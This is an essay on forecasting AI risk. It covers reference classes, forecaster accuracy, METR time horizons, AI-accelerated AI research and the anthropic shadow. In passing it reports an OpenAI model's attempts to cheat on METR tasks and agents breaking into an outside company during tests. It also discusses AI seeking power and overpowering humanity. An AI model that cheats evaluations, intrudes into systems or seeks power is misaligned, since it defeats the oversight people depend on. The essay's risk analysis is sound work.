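Refusing to state a probability doesn't stop a policy from depending on one. Suppose a measure costs C and would cut the chance of a disaster by a fraction r, and the disaster would cause a loss L. If p is the chance of the disaster without the measure, the measure is worth its cost when

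p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

A hypothetical safety rule costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if that chance were below 1%, even if it never states a probability.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, discusses the risk of extinction from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about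 1 in 100 launches. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' rough figure, made without a large sample, was far closer to that record than the official one.

The experts in this example did understand the machine, however, and some of them had designed the part that failed. Price admits that AI experts have a much less direct connection to systems that don't exist yet. So the example shows that expert judgement can be valuable without statistics, but it doesn't establish that this is true of judgements about future AI systems.

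Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who has to prove what. Price compares an emergency room, which treats many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He would treat warnings about AI as the emergency room treats chest pain, so anyone who dismisses them has to be very sure. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI more as a court treats a conviction. Each rule makes sense for some measures. Compulsory reporting of AI accidents is a small burden and needs little proof, while a ban on open models would take something away from many people and so needs more.

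One objection to Price's principle is that it would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but his reply depends on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and for those the value of p hardly matters. One reader of their essay asked whether policies should also help on balance if the risk is high, and whether anyone so uncertain about the risk could be confident that restricting AI would increase the danger. Both are fair questions. Some measures are worth having only if the risk is substantial, and anyone who rules them all out is betting that it isn't. Another reader noted that it is unclear what "the risk without the measure" means for AI, because companies make their systems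 more controllable anyway to sell them. That makes r at least as hard to estimate as p.

### Splitting an unprecedented event into parts

An unprecedented event can have parts with precedents. In an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville recommends tracing the chain of events that would lead to the outcome and comparing it with more routine events. A nuclear war would differ from earlier wars, but it would probably escalate in similar ways. He thinks earlier inventions can be instructive even for superintelligent AI, and that a loose comparison is better than none.

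De Neufville gives two examples of reasoning about unprecedented events, one successful and one not. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the bomb's designers worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. They worked through the physics and correctly concluded that the reaction would die out. In 1954, the designers of a new hydrogen bomb assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in it would add to the explosion. The other did too, and the bomb was 2.5 times as powerful as they expected. Its fallout exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation. Both groups reasoned carefully, but the second missed a step. He concludes that forecasts of such events should remain highly uncertain.

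Splitting an estimate into factors works better for early AI systems than for extinction. To predict deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals, a forecaster could multiply the number of attacks a year, the share that shut down treatment and the deaths per shutdown, after adjusting each for AI. Some past data exist for all three, unlike the 50% figures in the four-layer model. But the adjustments for AI are still guesses, and multiplying the factors compounds their errors. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product could typically be wrong by a factor of about 3^√4 = 9. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81.

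### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters can also earn trust by predicting things that will soon be known. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers and shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
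|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four failures aren't independent, since the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters also weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports similar results from an earlier forecasting contest, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated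 the growth of computing power and the number of publications.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because domain experts had done worse in past research. The scoring doesn't support this for AI. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the experts were more accurate on AI progress. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

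More recent forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the results came out. That was only five of the 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of them. The institute still concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

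In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At the time of the forecast, the limit was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Experts and superforecasters have both raised their expectations of how much AI will affect society since 2025, superforecasters by more.

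### From progress to harm

The tournament doesn't support the inference that the people who were most accurate about AI progress are also right about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. One likely reason is that the short-range questions didn't separate the two camps. The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-range indicators, and Karger and colleagues found that the most worried made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. Where both camps make the same short-range predictions, the results can't be used to judge which camp is right about extinction.

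Harm depends not only on a system's capability but also on who uses it, what they use it for, and how well others defend themselves. Many observers overestimated AI's effect on elections while forecasters were underestimating its progress in mathematics. Even a correct forecast of a test score may be of little help in predicting practical effects. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question defined parity by graduate exams, which they thought were too poor a guide even to predict whether AI would replace workers.

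Errors about progress still matter for forecasts of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at nearly everything. If these were the only two possibilities and q is the chance of rapid progress, then

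overall risk = 10% × q + 2% × (1 − q)

Raising q from 20% to 60% raises the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. Predicting progress perfectly would let someone correct q, but it wouldn't help with the 2% and the 10%, which are judgements about harm that nobody has been able to test.

The panel also forecast smaller disasters, which early AI systems could cause. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. Both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% to 18% chance of one by then.

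Other experts have given much higher figures. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks surely aren't independent, and the definition of catastrophe included "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as well as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the gap between these figures and the lower ones suggests that expert estimates of harm depend heavily on the wording of the question, even for the next five years.

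Some forecasts of harm can soon be checked. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects this to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. By 2031, it expects $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Comparing these forecasts with actual losses would test how well forecasters predict harm itself instead of exam scores. The test will be imperfect because reported losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the total doesn't show how much of the damage was due to AI.

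## Whether new capabilities put AI outside past classes

Last year's fraud losses are a good guide to next year's only if next year's AI is much like last year's. Many people who worry about AI argue that it won't be, because AI can do things no earlier technology could and each generation of AI can do things the one before it couldn't. If they are right, we can't treat AI as exchangeable with steamboats and drugs, or even the AI of 2027 as exchangeable with the AI of 2022.

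*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post written about a year after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, makes the first of these claims. It says that earlier technologies complemented human thinking, while AI emulates it. The post concedes that AI may spread slowly, as electricity did. But the speed of adoption depends on institutions, and a technology that takes decades to spread could still bring a larger change than any before it.

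The post also quotes the Roman poet Lucretius on the man who thinks a small river mighty because he has never seen a larger one. Most past forecasts of a complete break with history were wrong, but dismissing every such forecast for that reason would also have ruled out farming and industry. Those two cases show only that a break is possible, so any reason to expect one from AI has to come from what AI does.

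### Four abilities

Most past technologies did not pursue goals, write software, copy themselves or help build their successors. Each of these abilities could break a different pattern in the historical record.

The first regularity is that a human operator decides what a machine does. A steamboat could explode, but its pilot chose where it went. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it, so it can do damage through actions that no person chose. But a goal alone doesn't enable an agent to do serious harm. In 2023 an anonymous developer told a program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it got no further than posting threats on Twitter.

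AI's ability to write software could weaken the argument that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that someone has to build a product around each new model, and that even a social media feed can need about a million lines of ordinary code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI now does much of this work, including writing about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This shortens one stage of diffusion, but other limits remain, such as the time it takes to retrain a hospital's staff or change a law.

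If AI can copy itself, damage may no longer stay local. Suppose a thousand machines each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, about ten fail every year. If they are copies that share one hidden flaw, the average is still ten a year, but all thousand might fail together about once a century. A ten-year record would then have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of containing no failures. The same problem can arise with AI that can't copy itself, because a company can install the same model everywhere.

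The fourth ability could leave less time to learn from accidents. American steamboats went about 40 years without effective rules, but when those rules came in 1852, the boats were still similar enough for lessons from earlier accidents to apply. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the systems may change before anyone finishes investigating what went wrong with the old ones.

None of these four abilities is completely new. Torpedoes have chased ships, compilers (programs that turn a programmer's instructions into machine code) have written code, worms have copied themselves, and engineers have long used computers to design computers. The argument that AI is new therefore depends on how well it does these things and on its doing all of them at once. Some dangers don't require any of the four abilities. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes biological weapons as the most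 concrete catastrophic risk. To add to that risk, AI would only have to reduce the skill a human attacker needs.

### How a record goes stale

A reference class becomes outdated when its members change faster than the record grows. The time horizon is a common measure of change in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

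If that length doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 8

If recorded AI accidents were spread evenly over the last five years, four fifths of them would involve systems from more than a year ago, with at most an eighth of the present time horizon. Half would involve systems from more than two and a half years ago, with time horizons at least about 180 times shorter than the present one (8^2.5 ≈ 180).

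This overstates the problem in two ways. The horizon didn't always grow so fast. METR's original data showed it doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing roughly 3.3-fold a year (METR, 2026). Accidents are also concentrated in recent years, because more people use AI every year. If accidents double annually, the latest year accounts for 16 of every 31 accidents in a five-year record, or about half.

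How much staleness matters depends on the growth of harm, which needn't match the growth of the horizon. Suppose harm grows by a factor of k each year and a forecaster predicts next year's harm from the average of the last five. The forecast is too low by a factor of

5 × (k − 1) × k⁵ / (k⁵ − 1)

For growth of 10% a year this is 1.3, which is tolerable. If harm doubles every year, it is 5.2.

A forecaster can correct for steady growth by extending the trend instead of taking the average. This works for harms such as fraud, which people already often commit with AI, but not for harms that past systems were too weak to cause, because those have no trend to extend. If past systems couldn't finish a week-long project, for example, there is no record of what happens when criminals have one that can.

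### What the measurements of 2026 support

Recent systems may have reached about that length. In November, METR added much longer tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had found the same rate in METR's earlier data but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which the November figures do not yet show.

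The measure has serious limits. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It has also warned that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. As of January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

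The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So part of the recorded growth in time horizons exaggerates how much the systems improved.

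AI also does worse where success is hard to check. The November tests included designing new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But success is easy to check in many crimes, such as theft, where the thief knows at once whether the money has arrived.

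The gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can handle with data on research inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, records of AI at work become outdated more slowly than METR's figures suggest.

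How capable a system appears depends heavily on the reliability required, and 80% isn't always the right standard. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A 46% success rate may be useless to an employer, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, five would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.54⁵). But they aren't fully independent. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only with the mixed third, so even with unlimited attempts GPT-5 would succeed on only about two thirds of those tasks.

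### AI that helps to build AI

The claim that accidents will leave no time to learn depends mostly on the fourth ability. The best evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that pace, Anthropic makes about two years of progress in one, and a record of AI accidents goes out of date in about half the time.

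METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's doubts. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

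People still run the research and mainly use AI as an assistant. At OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run its models. Even so, AI helps enough for OpenAI to treat that help as a risk. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

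Some people who consider the risk high draw drastic conclusions from this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that if AI goes through such a feedback loop, the resulting systems will be able to invent weapons very quickly and easily overpower humanity. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people who fear such disasters think a few years is more likely than a few months, though they take the risk seriously even for 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is also very worried, calls it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future in 2027.

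Cotra is describing superhuman AI. If she is right, the record of early systems is useless for predicting what comes after them, but her argument has much less bearing on the harm that early systems will do.

### Can the novelty argument lose?

Sceptics complain that "AI is different" can be used to protect a claim from any evidence. When they point out that rulers have held down rebellious populations for thousands of years, the reply is that superhuman AI would be cleverer than any rebel. When they point out that no company has dismissed all its programmers to buy more computers, the reply is that a better system would find a way round the shortage of computing power. Because nobody has seen the future system, people can credit it with whatever powers support their argument, and nothing that present systems do can refute them. This may be why well-informed people with the same facts put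 the risk of catastrophe at anything from 1% to 50%.

The sceptics add that pure reasoning has a poor record even at explaining past events. Historians with full archives still argue about what ended slavery, and economists still argue about how much the internet added to growth. It would therefore be surprising if people could work out the effects of an unprecedented technology from first principles.

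But history can't answer every question about AI either. It is good evidence about how fast firms adopt new machines. It is poor evidence about whether AI could do all mental work, because there was never much reason to think that electricity or television could. For early AI systems, the complaint is also easier to meet, since the systems exist and people can watch what they do. Anyone who says these systems break the old regularities should be able to say what would show it:

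| Past regularity | Would count for a break | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators stay in charge | Agents often do serious damage that no one intended, before anyone can stop them | People chose nearly all the serious harm, or could easily have stopped it |
| Slow diffusion | Organisations hand over whole jobs within a year or two of AI being able to do them | AI still does few hours of work years after it could do more |
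| Local damage | One flaw or attack hits thousands of organisations before they can repair it | Failures mostly stay inside the organisation where they begin |
| Time to learn from accidents | New kinds of accident keep arriving before rules for the old ones take effect | Accidents per user fall after each round of fixes |

The observations also need a date, such as five years from now, because a prediction that a break will come eventually can't be proved wrong. Each observation should be something that only one side expects. Higher test scores don't qualify, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid improvement too. Hanania remarks in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who consider AI normal look at markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Market data are a good test of diffusion, but they would give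 little warning of an accident inside a laboratory.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that one regularity can fail while another holds. Agents broke into an outside company during tests, which is some evidence against the first regularity. The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in office work supports the second. Someone can reasonably expect AI to change employment slowly and still expect its accidents to be unlike those of earlier machines.

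Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves what a person using it can do. One way to test the claim comes from chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By around 2013, according to the post, the person added nothing. One can run the same comparison in other work by removing the person and checking whether the results get worse.

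Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The post claims that evidence is already refuting both. For forecasting, it cites a finding that AI beats the median member of the public and a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will equal superforecasters by mid-2027. The comparison with the public is not evidence about trained people, and while the projection could be, AI that equals superforecasters would not yet outperform them.

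### A separate class for each ability

Even if no past technology resembles AI as a whole, a forecaster can still find a class of past cases for each of its abilities. Computer worms and germs show what happens when things copy themselves, invasive species show what newcomers do to established species, and the Spanish conquests show what small groups with better weapons can do. Steinhardt partly did this when he looked for the causes of past catastrophes.

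*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay about superhuman AI, gives precedents for 13 kinds of risk. For the risk that a more capable newcomer takes over, it cites Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam. For the risk that AI seeks power whatever its final goal, it cites cancer, which diverts the body's blood supply and evades the immune system without intending anything. Its example of Stuxnet, a computer worm, also applies to early AI systems. Stuxnet searched for the equipment that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges and made the centrifuges spin until they broke, while it sent the operators normal readings.

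These precedents are good evidence that such harms can happen, but they can't show how often, because the essay collects cases in which the newcomer won. If superior newcomers ruined their hosts 1% of the time, a search through a thousand cases would still find ten examples, and the list would look much the same if the rate were 90%. One commenter pointed out that immune systems usually keep cancer and parasites in check well enough for life to flourish, and that most governments are not controlled by their own soldiers. The essay's author agreed that including successful defences would have made it stronger.

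The missing cases are easy to find. In 1528, seven years after Cortés took the Aztec capital, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four survived. Cortés had powerful local allies, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war among people already weakened by disease, so better weapons alone did not decide these outcomes. For invasive species, ecologists have a rule of thumb that about a tenth of the species introduced to a new place establish themselves and about a tenth of those become pests, although mammals and birds do so much more often.

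Another of the essay's examples, a Soviet factory that met its production target by making huge, useless nails, turned out to be fictional. A commenter traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. Another reader then supplied a real case, in which a Soviet official had almost all of his region's cattle slaughtered to reach a target for meat. The general point about targets still holds, but the exchange shows how easily someone who wants an example of a pattern can find one.

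A forecaster with unbiased rates for every class would still have to combine them. No past case has all four abilities, so the class that fits AI best contains no past cases. Stuxnet, for example, copied itself but didn't build its successor, and Cortés pursued goals but couldn't copy himself. Classes chosen by ability are more useful for narrower questions, such as how fast malicious code spreads and how long repairs take.

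### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make the most direct argument that early failures will understate later ones in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure will certainly happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect the result to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes. And one shouldn't do what one expects to make things worse. It follows from these premises that one shouldn't make AI safer. They present this as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

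The mistake in this argument is to count only the first failure, when failures can happen more than once. Suppose a failure in year t does t units of damage. With a 50% chance of failure each year, the first failure comes in year 2 on average and does 2 units of damage. A safety measure that halves the chance delays the first failure to year 4 on average and doubles its average damage to 4 units. But the measure also halves the expected total damage over ten years, from 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27.5 units to 13.75.

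Cappelen and colleagues reply that if the reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. In this example it doesn't, because safety halves the number of failures. Their conclusion follows only if the first failure prevents later ones, perhaps by frightening people into stopping. Yet they doubt that people would learn fast enough from failures, because learning depends on slow and fallible regulators and engineers. Learning less would reduce the benefit of failing early.

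The premise that failures get worse matters more for forecasting than the conclusion about safety. It means that past records of how severe accidents are, as well as how many occur, can become outdated, so the average damage done by early systems is too low a forecast for their successors. The Tenerife collision is an example from aviation. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that safety checklists helped bring about larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, though they think air travel was worth it.

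Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so neither the *Sultana* nor Tenerife would qualify. Smaller accidents with early AI could still be useful if they led people to add safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such safeguards might be worth having, because they would also slow a larger failure. Their premise concerns what to expect on average, so it doesn't guarantee that early accidents will be small. Damage depends on what people connect a system to as well as on how capable it is, so a weak program in charge of a power grid could do more harm than a strong one on a laptop.

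## Whether survival has filtered the record of past disasters

The record of past disasters may look mild because only survivors could write it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this bias and gave a simple formula for it.

### How much of a disaster survival can hide

Suppose that a disaster had probability P in some past period, and that humanity would have survived it with probability Q. People can be here afterwards in two ways. Either the disaster didn't happen, which has probability 1 − P, or it happened and they survived, which has probability PQ. So survivors find the disaster in their past with probability

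PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the chance of a disaster, P, is 10%. If the chance of surviving one, Q, is also 10%, then only 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, of survivors have a disaster in their past, and survivors who estimated the risk from their own record would understate it by a factor of about nine. If Q is 99%, the share is 0.099/0.999, or 9.9%, which is very close to the true risk of 10%.

The understatement is at most a factor of 1/Q. For smaller disasters, Q is in effect the share of people who survive, because that is the chance that a randomly chosen person is alive to remember the event. The true rate of catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity, the threshold for Steinhardt's list, would then be at most about 1% higher than the recorded rate. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, it would be at most 11% higher, and for accidents the size of the *Sultana*, around one part in a million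 higher. The filter therefore matters for extinction but hardly at all for the harms people expect from early AI systems, nearly all of which would leave most people alive.

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in natural disasters. Their example is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000. They suppose that an eruption on this scale has an even chance of happening in a million years and that humans would survive it one time in ten. Survivors looking back over a million years would then find such an eruption only one time in 11, so the real probability is 5.5 times what they would estimate from their record. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability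 estimates".

Survival has probably biased estimates of how often a hazard occurs if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, scientists are unsure how common it is, and the estimates come mostly from traces on Earth. Asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very large solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree. Man-made dangers mostly don't, because the distant past contains almost no information about them.

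### Ten harmless inventions

The shadow could nevertheless make a large difference to Freitas-Groff's estimate for threatening inventions, 1/(2 + 2n). The estimate falls from 50% to 4.5% after ten harmless inventions entirely because we survived them. If we were bound to find a clean record however dangerous the inventions had been, the record would be no evidence of the level of risk, and the estimate would still be 50%.

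The estimate would also be 50% after a thousand harmless inventions, which is hard to believe. If each of ten inventions had a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten once in 1,024 tries. If each had a 1% chance, humanity would survive about 90% of the time. Our survival is therefore about 900 times more likely at the lower figure, and anyone who sets this evidence aside needs a strong reason.

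Even that reason could only return forecasters to the probability they started with, such as 1%, so it would not make the shadow alarming by itself.

### Survival as evidence

The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The misses need an explanation, even though the prisoner wouldn't be there to wonder about them if he had been hit, and they are good evidence that the marksmen never meant to kill him.

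Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) similarly argues, against Ćirković and colleagues, that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not have had different evidence. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), also rejects the idea and is listed on the EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* topic page.

Thomas accepts that survivors see fewer dangerous events than the true rate implies. He adds that survival is also evidence of a low rate, and shows that the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose again that people have a one in ten chance of surviving each supervolcano eruption. They look back over 11 periods and find a single eruption. They compare the hypothesis that eruptions happen in one period out of two with the hypothesis that they happen in one out of 11.

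| | Eruption in 1 period out of 2 | Eruption in 1 period out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. But the top row favours the lower rate by a factor of about 280, so the evidence as a whole favours it by a factor of 72. One head in 11 tosses of a coin would give exactly the same factor for the same two hypotheses.

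The general formula shows why. The chance of surviving n periods with k eruptions is

(number of ways to order them) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The deadliness of eruptions appears only in Qᵏ, which is the same for every value of P, so it drops out when one compares different rates. Ćirković and colleagues give an equivalent expression in the general version of their model, and it leads to the ordinary estimate there too. Their factor of 5.5 applies when the rate is already known. If that rate is one in two, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only one period out of 11, which is 5.5 times lower. But finding eruptions in one period out of 11 does not justify concluding that the rate is one in two.

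Thomas thinks the shadow seems plausible because familiar cases of biased samples mislead us. In one of his examples, a researcher picks ten people over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, it would be excellent evidence. Humanity's position seems closer to the second case, since nobody searched the histories of many human species and chose ours because it had survived.

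Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Her existence doesn't depend on the Earth's volcanoes, so no anthropic shadow affects her, and she can estimate the risk of eruptions from the record in the ordinary way. If she and a human share everything they know about the Earth's history, they differ only in who is the Martian and who is the human, and Thomas can't see how that could be evidence about volcanoes for either of them.

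### Which observers count

Defenders of the anthropic shadow could reply that there was, in effect, a search through many histories. Suppose that a billion planets have each produced a species that makes dangerous inventions, and that each invention has a 50% chance of killing the species that made it. About a million species will still survive ten inventions. If we compare ourselves only with observers who have got that far, all of them have a clean record whether the risk is high or low, so we can't infer the risk from our own record.

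This reply works only if there are many planets and we compare ourselves only with observers who have also survived ten inventions. If there were only one planet, nobody might well survive ten inventions when the risk is high, so the fact that somebody did is informative. Our survival is also informative if we compare ourselves with observers at every stage, including those whose species died at its first or second invention, because few of them reach ten when the risk is high.

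The table applies these assumptions to the ten inventions: there are many planets, a species' population stays constant until it dies out, and the species never runs out of dangerous inventions.

| Assumption about observers | Estimated risk of the next invention |
|---|---|
| We are a random draw from observers who have survived ten inventions | 50% |
| We are a random draw from observers at every stage | 12.5% |
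| A hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts | 4.5% |
| Survival is ordinary evidence | 4.5% |

The first two rows are versions of the self-sampling assumption that differ only in the class of observers. The 12.5% figure comes from a rough calculation. It is higher than 4.5% because, if inventions were very safe, species would last so long that hardly anyone would live as early as the tenth invention. This has the same effect as adding one extinction to the record, which gives (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 11) = 12.5%. The third row is the self-indication assumption, which adds exactly enough weight to populous worlds to cancel that effect.

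So whether survival has hidden the danger of past inventions depends on a choice of reference class, this time a class of observers. Thomas would rather not make our reasoning about ordinary risks depend on this choice. He would match expectations to the known chances in normal situations, such as a coin toss, and not worry about what people should believe if they have no idea who or where they are. That seems sensible, although it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the unusual case is more basic than the normal ones.

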